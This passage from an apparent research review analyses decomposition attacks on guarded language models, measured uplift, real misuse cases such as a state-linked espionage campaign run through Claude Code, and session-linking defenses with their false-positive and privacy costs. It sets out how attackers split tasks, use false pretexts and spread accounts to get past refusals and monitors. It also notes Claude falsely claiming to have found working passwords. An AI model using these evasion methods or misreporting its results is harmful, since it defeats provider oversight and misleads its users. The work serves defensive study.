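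Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about investigating misuse after it has happened. An analyst can review hundreds of requests from an account instead of one, and can take as much time as the case needs. The analyst may also have evidence from outside the conversations, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text, and can use it to work out what the fragments were for. But in 2024 they had no reliable evidence of how well companies' monitoring worked, and an investigation that starts after an attack can only help prevent later ones.

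## How much harm can be assembled from separately harmless answers?

Researchers measure how much a guarded model helps an attacker by comparing attacks that use it with attacks that don't. They call the difference uplift. At least three experiments have measured uplift from external assembly. Two date from 2024 and used models that companies have since replaced several times. Those two showed that the attack works and how to measure it, but their success rates are a poor guide to current models.

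### Planting flaws in secure code

In the coding attack described in the previous section, a guarded model writes a secure program and a weak model adds a security flaw. To measure how often this works, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming problems and suggest three flaws for each, for a total of 300 tasks. One problem was to write a script that lets people upload files to a single folder, and one of the suggested flaws would let an attacker write files elsewhere on the server.

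The researchers paired three versions of Claude 3 with five openly available models. GPT-4 judged the results, counting an attempt as a success only if the program seemed to work without further changes and contained the chosen flaw.

In one baseline, a single model received the whole task in one prompt. In the other, a single model carried out both steps, writing the program and then adding the flaw. The two-step baseline is important because working in steps can improve a model's output even without another model's help.

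| Weak model | Alone, one prompt (%) | Alone, two steps (%) | With Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B succeeded in about 3% of tasks at best, because it rarely wrote a program that worked. Together they succeeded in 43% of tasks. Having one model do both steps barely helped Llama 2 70B and made Mistral 7B worse, so the gain came from combining the models.

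The size of the gain depended heavily on the weak model. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of tasks without help, and Opus added about 25 percentage points. Opus added only 6 points to Mixtral 8x7B's result, which could be chance. Llama 2 13B succeeded in only 4% of tasks, even when it started from Opus's code. An attacker therefore also needs a weak model that is willing and able to carry out the malicious step.

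The main limitation is that GPT-4 judged the outputs. Jones and colleagues had about 12,000 of them, too many for security experts to check at a reasonable cost. GPT-4 may have overrated Claude's polished code, but it would have had to do so very often to turn a true rate near 3% into 43%. The problems are also invented, and they resemble coursework more than the software that companies depend on. A real attacker would still have to get somebody to install the program.

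### Measuring leaked information

A program either contains the flaw or doesn't, but an answer can bring an attacker partway to knowing something. In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues propose a measure of this partial progress. It applies to the inferential adversary of the previous section, who learns from permitted answers. Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before using the guarded model, and p the probability afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is then

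> p × log(p / p₀).

Suppose a question has four options and the adversary starts with no idea which is right, so p₀ is 0.25. If the guarded model's answers raise the probability to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. If they raise it only to 0.5, the leakage is 0.35.

The logarithm alone would measure how much the probability grew. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by p because the same growth can matter a lot or very little. An adversary who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 has nearly learned the answer, while one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009 still has almost no idea, although both probabilities grew ninefold. The leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

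However, the measure rewards an adversary for becoming confident in the right answer but barely penalises confidence in a wrong one. An adversary might read useless answers from the guarded model and become certain of one of the four options at random. A quarter of the time, that option is correct and the leakage is 1.39. The rest of the time, p and the leakage both fall to zero. The average is 0.35, the same as for an attack that raised the probability of the right answer to 0.5 on every question. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating how much an adversary learned.

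The researchers used WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. They selected biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. The adversary was a small model, either Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. It could consult a larger model, but Llama Guard checked everything that passed between them.

The decomposition attack ran in rounds. The small model wrote subquestions, noted whatever was relevant in the larger model's replies, and used its notes to write more subquestions. At the end, it used its notes to choose an option. Glukhov and colleagues compared this attack with the PAIR jailbreak, which keeps rewriting a single request. Both typically involved six exchanges with the larger model.

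| Adversary and subject | Leakage: decomposition | Leakage: PAIR | p-value of the difference | Flags per attack: decomposition | Flags per attack: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.034 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.317 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.0055 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.0004 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

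Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons and triggered the filter between three and seven times less often. The evidence is strong for Llama but weaker for Mistral. Chance could easily explain Mistral's difference in chemistry, and its difference in biology would no longer be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the gap. PAIR has to find a prompt that gets past the filter and also produces a clear answer to the question the filter is meant to block, and these aims conflict. A decomposition attack can instead gather a little information from every reply.

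### Questions that guarded models refuse

WMDP has a drawback as a test of misuse. In their 2025 study, Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. An attacker has no reason to split up a question that a good model will answer directly. Brown and colleagues therefore set out to collect questions that guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer:

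1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous.
2. DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, which were willing to answer, attempted each new question. The researchers kept it only if all three chose the same option, which they then treated as correct.
3. They discarded questions that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were willing to answer.
4. They tested the rest on two weaker models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, and kept those that the models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

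Only about 1% of the candidates survived, which left 50 biology questions. Brown and colleagues then define uplift on a set of tasks T as

> Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly.

In the main experiment, the attacker was Qwen 2.5 7B. It split each question into subtasks, sent them to a guarded model and chose an option after reading the replies. In an improved version, the researchers first trained it on harmless questions to write better subtasks, and let it write more of them. They also ran four ordinary jailbreaks for comparison. Each attack could call the guarded model up to 12 times per question. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

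| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |

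With GPT-5, the score rose from 1.3% for direct questions to 45.3% with the standard attack and 50.6% with the improved one. The uplift is much smaller than this rise because refusals count as wrong answers, which puts GPT-5's direct score far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The weak model alone scored close to 25%, so by the formula the uplift is about 20 points for the standard attack and 26 for the improved one.

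A stricter baseline lowers the gain again. When Qwen 2.5 7B split the questions and answered the subtasks itself, it scored between 28% and 33%, so GPT-5's answers added about 20 points to the improved attack. This is still a substantial gain from a model that refused almost every question when asked directly.

GPT-5 also refused just over half the subtasks, so the weak model often failed to make them look harmless. An attacker whose subtasks looked more harmless might do better, provided the answers were still useful.

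Decomposition was clearly the best attack only on o3 and GPT-5, and it led narrowly on GPT-4o. On the other four models, at least one ordinary jailbreak did as well or better, although an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. Brown and colleagues argue that decomposition has the greatest advantage against the safest models, since a model that resists jailbreaks may still answer an ordinary-looking question. GPT-5 fits this explanation well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits it less well, because it also refused nearly every direct question, yet a jailbreak worked on it just as well as the improved decomposition did.

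The researchers also tried decomposition on the original WMDP questions, which guarded models answer freely, to test whether splitting a question helps simply by making the models do more work on it. It lowered the scores. Splitting a question evidently loses some information, so it helps an attacker only when the model would otherwise refuse. Disguises that hid the goal similarly reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions.

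### How much the weak model matters

The uplift would shrink if the attacker had a better model of their own. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with four much larger openly available models in place of Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions correctly with or without GPT-5's help, while Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 68% to 78% with help.

Llama 3.1 405B's score rose much more, from 34% to 71%, but it started low partly because of the model's refusals. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove most of its refusals with some further training, so 34% understates what an attacker could do with it. Some of the apparent uplift comes from using a model that complies to get around one that refuses, and an attacker doesn't need GPT-5 for that.

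On these 50 questions, a defense that stopped every decomposition attack on GPT-5 would not have lowered the score of an attacker who had Qwen3-235B. The comparison may be biased toward Qwen3, because a Qwen3 model helped decide which answers were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did raise Qwen3-235B's score from 73% to 85%. Brown and colleagues also point out that a guarded service can help in ways the test doesn't measure, such as by running faster than the attacker's own computer or offering better tools.

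The sample is also small, at 50 questions. If these are treated as a sample from a wider set, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between the two forms of decomposition could be due to chance. No expert checked the answers that the three models agreed on. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions. The uplift on these was smaller, partly because guarded models refused fewer of them.

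Multiple-choice questions also make the attacker's job easier because the weak model can use the four possible answers to work out what to ask about. Somebody planning a real attack has no such list. Choosing the right option also doesn't show that they could carry out the work, particularly in biology.

DecompBench, the simulated workplace described earlier, is more realistic in that its tasks require actions instead of a choice among four options. It also covers models from 2026, and splitting the tasks got past most of their refusals. But it has no unguarded baseline for the split tasks, so it can't show how much uplift the attacker gained.

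### Espionage presented as security testing

Companies' reports of misuse show how much real attackers reveal, although nobody can rerun a real attack without the model to see what difference it made. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered the group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

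The group had built software that split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses, testing passwords and extracting data, and assigned them to separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate by itself, and Claude performed it without access to the wider malicious context. The software tracked the attack and combined results from many sessions.

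This resembles the arrangement in the mosaic argument, but the operators also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defenses. When the plan is missing, a defense has too little evidence, but a false story may make even plenty of evidence look innocent. The defense could compare the story with the agent's actions, or require proof that the client had agreed to the test. Neither check helps against an attacker who makes no claim and asks only for ordinary work.

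Claude's contexts seem to have held a good deal of evidence of an attack. Anthropic reports that Claude tried stolen passwords on one internal system after another, created a hidden account so the attackers could return, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It also documented the attack's progress and kept its working context across sessions lasting several days. A security tester might do some of this, but it's hard to see why a client would pay someone to assess the intelligence value of its secrets. So the campaign is only partly an example of a plan kept outside the context. Better judgement about the text Claude already had might have stopped some of it sooner.

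The sustained nature of the attack eventually exposed the group. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human team could have typed. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. That figure doesn't measure uplift, because a well-funded group might have broken into the same organisations with more staff. The attackers relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can download. Claude also made their work harder at times by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Lower accuracy was also a drawback in the experiments on assembly.

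### Job fraud and a bombing

The job fraud that OpenAI reported also mixed requests that seemed harmless with requests that hinted at the fraud. A request for a cover letter could leave out that the applicant was fictitious, but the later requests for excuses hinted at it.

The activity came from dozens of accounts, and Brown and colleagues infer that a provider has to reason across many users' histories to defend against such a fraud. The problem affects more than one company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) also describes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea.

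The uplift in this case could last for months. A cover letter is one document, but these operators also used models to do the work once an applicant appeared to have been hired. If they couldn't have done the job themselves, the deception depended on the model's skill. The individual programming tasks would probably look like any other employee's.

The Las Vegas bombing is weaker evidence because nothing in the three questions quoted in the previous section shows that the attacker was deliberately dividing up a larger request. He may simply have asked what he wanted to know. Police made the questions public after the explosion, which killed one person and injured seven.

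Brown and colleagues cite a Reuters report describing the case as the first in the United States in which ChatGPT helped someone build a particular device. But none of the three questions they quote is about how to build anything, and a search engine could probably have answered them all. The case therefore doesn't show that the answers made the attack possible or more deadly.

### Cases reported in 2026

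Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Users revealed much more in some cases than in others.

| Operation | What users told Claude | What stayed outside | How Anthropic noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda on radio in the Central African Republic | Topics, pro-Russian talking points, and instructions to remove signs of AI writing | Most of the planning, which took place offline | A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group |
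| Political posts in Kenya | Topics, talking points, hashtags, and an instruction to make batches of 50 posts look spontaneous | The choice of messages, and who wanted them | A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender |
| Surveillance software for Iranian security units | Specifications for the software, and sometimes an open request for profiling or propaganda | Other operators' use of the finished tools | Not disclosed |
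| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | The overall mission, in a setup file used for hundreds of sessions | Very little | The company's own investigation |

The operations in Kenya and the Central African Republic come closest to a plan kept outside the context. Anthropic says that the Kenyan operator had settled the core messages beforehand and used Claude to produce many posts that sounded authentic. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. A defense that blocked writing lively posts in bulk would also interfere with ordinary marketing. However, the instruction to conceal that the posts belonged to a political campaign was in the conversation, so a strict monitor could have flagged it.

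The propagandists in the Central African Republic were less discreet. They had Claude draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and they forged government documents. They also had Claude score staff articles against political criteria. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, they gave it a neutral label and continued the same scoring. This is closer to GTG-1002's false story than to a missing plan, because the users covered up evidence that had already appeared. A defense that checked the new label against the earlier wording would have detected that it referred to the same political weighting.

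The report describes nine influence operations. Anthropic found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and it credits outside tips for the other two. Those two are also the only ones in which it says the users had done most of the planning or chosen the core messages beforehand. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if a provider's traffic contains less evidence when users plan elsewhere.

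The Iranian case shows how harm can depend on the way someone uses a finished product. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling or propaganda, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards didn't stop many of the requests for surveillance software. Some of the tools, such as a page for stealing national identity numbers, should have been easy to recognise as harmful. Others, such as a web interface for a case-management system, resemble software that many organisations need. The operators could then enter people's names and beliefs into the system without Claude.

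A late ban may achieve little, as a related case in Mali shows. A consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system runs on the service's own computers and uses local models to write files on individuals. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which interrupted the design work but left the finished system running. The intent was visible in this case, since the consultant asked Claude to remove the check for a warrant. But any defense that waits for further evidence also risks acting too late when the product will work without the model.

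In the influence operations, by contrast, the text often did little damage because most of the content Anthropic found attracted few or no real readers. The Kenyan posts stayed within a network of fake accounts and paid influencers, while a radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast the Russian material every day. A language model can write the text for either operation, but the harm depends on whether the operator can reach an audience.

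Attackers don't always hide their plans. In the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, the setup file described an operation to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", and Claude received this mission in hundreds of sessions. Keeping the plan in the context saved the operator from explaining the work again each time. An attacker who removes the plan loses this convenience and may get less useful answers. Defenses that read the context can therefore still catch people who value convenience over secrecy.

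It's harder to say how common the careful attackers are. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, not because they were typical. In a broader analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concludes that orchestration, more than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. That fits the argument that the valuable part of an attack is the structure that joins the pieces. But automated safeguards or Anthropic's investigators had identified every account in the analysis, so the data would miss any attackers who spread their work over separate contexts and never looked suspicious in any of them.

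## Can linking sessions and accounts recover the missing intent?

If all the requests in an attack go through one provider, they leave a trail in its records even when they are spread over several contexts. A stateful defense can use this trail, but it first has to work out which requests belong together. Researchers have tried linking requests by the account that sent them, by the files and addresses they mention, and by their subject matter.

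### Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts

Brown and colleagues (2025) first tried to improve a detector that reads one prompt at a time. Training Llama Guard on a fifth of the prompts from the same attacks raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.89 on jailbreaks and from 0.60 to 0.76 on decomposed subtasks. The subtasks remained much harder to detect than the jailbreaks, even with training examples from the exact attack, which few defenders would have.

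The researchers then judged users instead of prompts, assuming that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one account. The simplest defense is a rolling window, in which a classifier reads the user's last k requests together. The classifier's context length limits k, and the researchers consider about 30 realistic. The window worked well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful. But if only one in 100 is harmful, a window of 30 contains at least one harmful request about a quarter of the time and at least two less than 4% of the time, so the classifier rarely has fragments to compare.

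Their alternative is a buffer, which keeps requests because they look suspicious and not because they are recent:

1. When a request arrives, the trained Llama Guard scores it for harm without any context.
2. The system keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests the user has ever sent, however old they are.
3. A second model reads these together, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign.
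4. If the label is "harmful", the service denies all the user's later requests.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. When the trained Llama Guard also served as the second model, AUC rose only slightly, from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The buffer therefore seems to need a model that can reason about what the requests have in common.

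The researchers also measured precision, the share of flags that are correct, with the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful cases.

| Share of harmful requests | Precision, single prompts | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

As harmful requests become rare, almost every flag on a single prompt is wrong. The buffer's precision barely changes, but it is low throughout, with more than four in five flags wrong. (The paper prints these error shares in a column labelled "FPR", although they are not false-positive rates.)

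The results in the bottom rows also look too good. If these tests used histories of at most 400 requests, most attackers with a rate of one harmful request in 4,000 would have sent none. The buffer could catch 90% of these attackers only by flagging nearly everyone, and its precision would then equal the share of attackers among the test users. The table is therefore weak evidence that the buffer withstands dilution. Brown and colleagues also say that mixing in harmless requests can still raise false positives significantly for every classifier they considered.

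One problem is that long histories make honest users look worse. Suppose the first classifier gives a high score to 10% of harmless requests. An honest user who has sent 400 requests then has about 40 high-scoring ones, enough to fill the buffer. An attacker who has also sent 400 requests, four of them real fragments, has a buffer that looks much the same.

The buffer also filters requests before anything compares them. This works if, as the researchers assume, fragments look at least slightly more harmful than ordinary requests. In the job fraud, the résumé and the reference are suspicious only together, so the buffer might discard both before the second model could connect them.

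### Following shared files and addresses

Agents leave richer records than chats because they open files, contact other computers and run programs. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to link sessions. It reconstructs 24 cyber campaigns from public reports, including GTG-1002's espionage and several North Korean employment schemes. Investigators directly observed the attackers using language models in 13 of the campaigns. In five others they inferred it or found it only in malware never seen in use, and in the remaining six it was unconfirmed.

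Claude Opus split each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments. The researchers made 100 variations of each campaign by changing details such as file names, and ran the fragments as separate sessions in an isolated test environment. One fragment often wrote a file that a later one needed, so the sessions shared file names but no conversation.

The detector then works on the records:

1. It treats every tool call, and every result a tool returns, as an event. It describes each event with 121 numbers, including which tool the agent used, whether the call succeeded, how much data it returned and what the neighbouring events were.
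2. It links events in the same session, events that mention the same file, web address or computer, and events whose instructions to a tool are nearly identical.
3. It joins linked events into chains. A weak link, such as a folder name that many users share, joins two events only if other links agree.
4. A trained classifier estimates the probability that each event belongs to an attack. A chain's score is the highest probability among its events.

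The published test measures only how well the detector classifies single events. It has no rule for blocking a user or stopping an attack, so it can't show how much harm the detector would prevent.

The results use F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of malicious events that the detector finds:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Seven classifiers had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96 on the combined data. For comparison, a detector has an F1 of about 0.85 if 90% of its flags are correct and it finds 80% of the malicious events. The best classifier was a graph neural network, which repeatedly mixes each event's description with those of the events linked to it.

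Mehta and colleagues contrast this with a safety judge that reads one prompt at a time and performs close to chance. But they designed the data to produce that result by having a language model rewrite each fragment the judge refused, for up to ten rounds, which raised the share accepted from about 60% to nearly 100%. The contrast confirms that a fragment can pass a single-prompt judge and still work, but not how many real fragments would pass.

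The high F1 scores also depend on how common the attacks were. When the researchers tested each campaign separately against all the harmless events, the best network's F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81. The lowest score was for Operation Dream Job, which had very few malicious events, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. Accuracy was 94.7%, which means the network flagged about 5% of harmless events. With that many false alarms, it could reach an F1 of 0.96 on the combined data only if malicious events made up about a third of the test or more.

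No real service has traffic like that. If one event in 1,000 were malicious and the network caught every malicious event but also flagged 5% of the rest, only 2% of its flags would be correct and its F1 would be about 0.04. Scoring a chain by its most suspicious event makes this worse, because a harmless chain of 30 events would have a nearly 80% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. A provider could raise the threshold, but would then miss more attacks.

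The classifiers could also have scored well partly by distinguishing real records from invented ones. The malicious records came from agents that actually ran the tools, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the harmless ones without running anything. The researchers matched the two sets on features such as length and output size, but acknowledge that other differences may remain. Three of the main types of link also connect events within one session, and the researchers didn't report how well the classifiers did without the links between sessions. It is therefore unclear how much of the classifiers' success comes from reuniting fragments.

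### Linking requests without knowing who sent them

Both of these designs lose evidence when an attacker changes accounts and the pieces share no file or address. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case for a provider, in which requests arrive in a single mixed stream with no reliable information about who sent them. Its defense links requests by content alone.

Ordinary measures of similarity don't work for linking requests that serve the same plan. In the paper's example, someone planning to burn down a house for the insurance money asks separately about overloaded circuits, outdated wiring and electrical cords. Those questions share a subject, but a request for a program that searches through folders has little text in common with a request about encryption, even though both could serve ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money.

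TwinGate therefore represents each request by two vectors, or lists of numbers. One comes from an ordinary language model and captures the literal meaning. The other comes from a model trained to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together. The system handles each request as follows:

1. It compares the literal vector with those of all stored requests. If an earlier request had almost exactly the same meaning, the new one receives the same verdict and the process ends.
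2. Otherwise, it compares the second vector with the stored ones. If the similarity to any earlier request passes a threshold, the system blocks the new request.
3. It stores both vectors and the verdict, whichever way the decision went.

Most of the work lies in training the second model. Write zᵢ for the vector of a malicious fragment i, zₚ for that of another fragment p with the same goal, and zᵢ·zₚ for their similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The model learns by reducing

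> −log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / c) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / c) ],

averaged over all the fragments p that share i's goal. The sum covers every other request in the training batch, harmless ones included, and the constant c controls how sharply the model separates them. Suppose a fragment has one partner and two harmless requests in its batch, and c is 0.5. If its similarity to all three is 0.2, the expression equals 1.10. If its similarity to the partner rises to 0.8, it falls to 0.47, so training pulls the partners together.

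Harmless requests appear only in the sum, so the training pushes them away from malicious fragments but never pulls them towards each other. When the researchers also pulled together harmless requests from the same task, performance collapsed. The training data includes the original harmful request as well, because each fragment has more in common with the overall goal than with the other fragments. Removing that request made the results substantially worse.

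Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, with about 8,700 malicious goals. They used the same three language models to split both malicious and harmless tasks into fragments, so that the fragments' style wouldn't reveal which were malicious. TwinGate blocked at least one request for about 77% of the malicious goals it hadn't encountered in training, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. A competing monitor that kept a window of recent requests had similar recall but wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests.

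Blocking one request doesn't undo the answers already given. TwinGate can't detect the first fragment of a new goal because it has nothing to match it with. On average, its first block came at position 2.65, so an attacker would already have about 1.65 answers. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one delayed the first block to position 3.40 and reduced recall to 73%. Requiring three delayed it to position 4.11 and reduced recall to 51%.

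TwinGate was also tested against attackers who try to evade it. An automated attack that splits up harmful goals succeeded about 99% of the time with no defense and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Rewording raised the rate against TwinGate to 16%. Attackers with full access to TwinGate's models, who optimized their requests against it, reached 18%. These are strong results, but the attack program made many failed attempts, and TwinGate stored them all and used them to recognize later ones. An attacker who needed fewer attempts would leave TwinGate fewer examples to use.

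A theorem in the paper limits how many fragments could avoid matching each other. If r is the smallest angle between two vectors that don't match, and all useful fragments lie within an angle R of the goal in a space of d dimensions, the number is at most

> (2R / r)ᵈ.

This limit offers little reassurance by itself. If 2R is twice r and d is 10, the limit is 1,024 fragments, while an attack may need only five. The experiments are better evidence that the defense works.

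However, these results don't fully establish that linking is the reason. Sun and colleagues compared TwinGate with existing single-request filters, but not with one trained on the same fragments. Such a filter might learn that questions about circuit overloads and house fires are often malicious in this dataset, without linking anything. TwinGate can't distinguish matching requests sent by one person from those sent by several, so it would treat an arsonist's three questions the same as one question each from an electrician, an insurer and a fire investigator. People ask all of these questions every day on a large service. The combination is unusual only if one person wants all the answers, and by design, TwinGate doesn't use that information.

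### A false-positive rate of 0.2%

A rate of 0.2% sounds small, but suppose a service receives a million requests a day. Suppose that 100 attackers are each pursuing one plan and sending five requests, which makes 500 malicious requests and 999,500 harmless ones. At TwinGate's reported rates:

- it blocks at least one request in 77 of the 100 plans;
- it also blocks 0.2% of 999,500 harmless requests, or about 2,000 a day.

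If each detected plan leads to one correct block, fewer than 4% of blocks are correct. Blocking three requests from each plan would raise that share only to about 10%. A wrong block denies an honest user one answer, so a company might accept this error rate for a narrow range of very dangerous subjects, but it couldn't reasonably ban 2,000 people a day on the same evidence.

The 0.2% might not hold at this scale either. TwinGate's intent score is the highest similarity to any stored request, so adding requests to its memory can raise later scores but never lower them. The test set was about a tenth of the dataset, or some 360,000 requests, and a service with a million requests a day would exceed that in about nine hours.

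A second, more careful check could remove many of the false alarms. Brown and colleagues (2026) use such a check to detect distributed agent attacks. Their monitor sorts incoming records of agent runs from all accounts into groups of related activity. When a group reaches a threshold, a language model reads the related runs together and judges whether they look like a coordinated campaign. This check can take into account what the runs would achieve jointly, which a similarity score doesn't measure. They tested the monitor on simulated traffic, with attacks hidden among a very large number of harmless coding sessions.

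### What linking still misses

To connect the fragments, the buffer needs a stable account, the FragBench detector mainly needs shared files or addresses, and TwinGate needs content that hints at the same goal. All three also need the fragments to reach the same provider. The linked requests must also look unusual together, because the total variation limit on detectors applies to linked requests as much as to single ones.

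The earlier job-fraud example shows how much detection depends on linking accounts. With 30 requests linked to each person, a rule that flagged anyone who made at least three requests for excuses to stay off camera caught about 66% of fraudsters. If each fraudster instead spreads the 30 requests evenly across ten accounts that the provider can't connect, the rule flags an account only if all three of its requests are for excuses. It then catches at least one account for only about 1.3% of fraudsters. The provider could flag every account with even one such request, but that would also flag 3% of honest applicants who had made three requests.

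Some research on linked sessions doesn't address this problem. *Magnet* (2026), which monitors how a user accumulates the parts of a harmful project across sessions, links activity by a single user ID and assumes that the attacker doesn't spread it over several accounts. Brown and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption but argue that it is safer than it seems. Opening many accounts takes effort and may require different payment details, and switching between them can look abnormal. Providers could make opening accounts harder by verifying identities. They also point out that Anthropic disrupted GTG-1002 partly by banning accounts, although Anthropic's report doesn't explain how the group had divided its work among them.

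Detecting a group of accounts is hardest when each one behaves normally. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies this problem for a different kind of misuse, in which someone collects a model's answers to copy the model. Each of the attacker's accounts sends as many requests as a typical user, so any evidence lies in the pattern across accounts. In the paper's simulations, 50 such accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the monitored accounts. In a service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05% and be much harder to find, so a method that succeeds in a small simulation may fail in a large service.

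Linking sessions and accounts can bring together everything a user told one provider, but it can't recover parts of a plan that the user never mentioned there. Another company may have answered some of the attacker's questions, and a model on the attacker's own computer may have answered others. The provider has no record of that work, and the requests it did receive may not suggest a plan even if it links them perfectly, as with the requests for secure programs in Jones and colleagues' coding experiment.

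### Privacy and mistaken suspicion

Every stateful defense has to keep information about people who have done nothing wrong, because there is no way to tell in advance which requests will matter. The buffer keeps relatively few requests per user, but they are the ones that look most alarming. For an honest person, these might be questions about an overdose, an abusive partner or a crime they are writing a novel about. The FragBench detector needs records of the files an agent opened and the computers it contacted, which could expose a company's confidential work.

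TwinGate stores no names or accounts, and its vectors are less readable than text, but they still represent what people asked. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping them indefinitely would violate privacy principles and exhaust storage. They found that one GPU with 40 GB of memory could hold about six million requests. That is about six days of traffic at a million requests a day, but about an hour at the system's top speed of 1,700 requests per second.

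Discarding old requests quickly helps attackers who wait between requests. The researchers therefore tested a version that merges similar old requests into one entry and keeps an entry longer if new requests match it. Even when an attack's fragments were spaced as far apart as possible, a database with room for a quarter of the traffic worked nearly as well as one that kept everything. Performance declined noticeably at 15% and fell sharply at 10%. Merging reduces how much the provider must store, but the system retains a trace of the most frequently matched subjects for longest.

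Mistaken suspicion does the most harm to people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as the students defending computer networks in the study by Campbell and colleagues. The buffer would collect a student's most alarming questions about malware over a whole competition, and one wrong label would cut off all further help. A ban during an attack could leave a network undefended, while refusing a single question would only be an inconvenience.

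The published false-positive rates are weak evidence about these users. Sun and colleagues removed from their harmless data any request that the source dataset or a safety classifier had marked as potentially unsafe. This kept mislabelled attacks out of the training data, but it probably also removed many legitimate questions about poisons, explosives and hacking. The true rate for a toxicologist or a security researcher could be far higher than 0.2%. TwinGate can also repeat its mistakes, because it gives a request that closely matches an earlier one the same verdict. If it wrongly blocks one researcher's question, it will also block colleagues who ask it in nearly the same words.

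Linking can also mistake different people for one person. The study of model copying treats each internet address as an account and acknowledges that this merges people who share an address. On a university network, one student's request for a résumé and another's request for a reference could look like the work of a single fraudster. A provider that links more aggressively to catch people with several accounts will make more of these mistakes.

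### Sharing signals between providers

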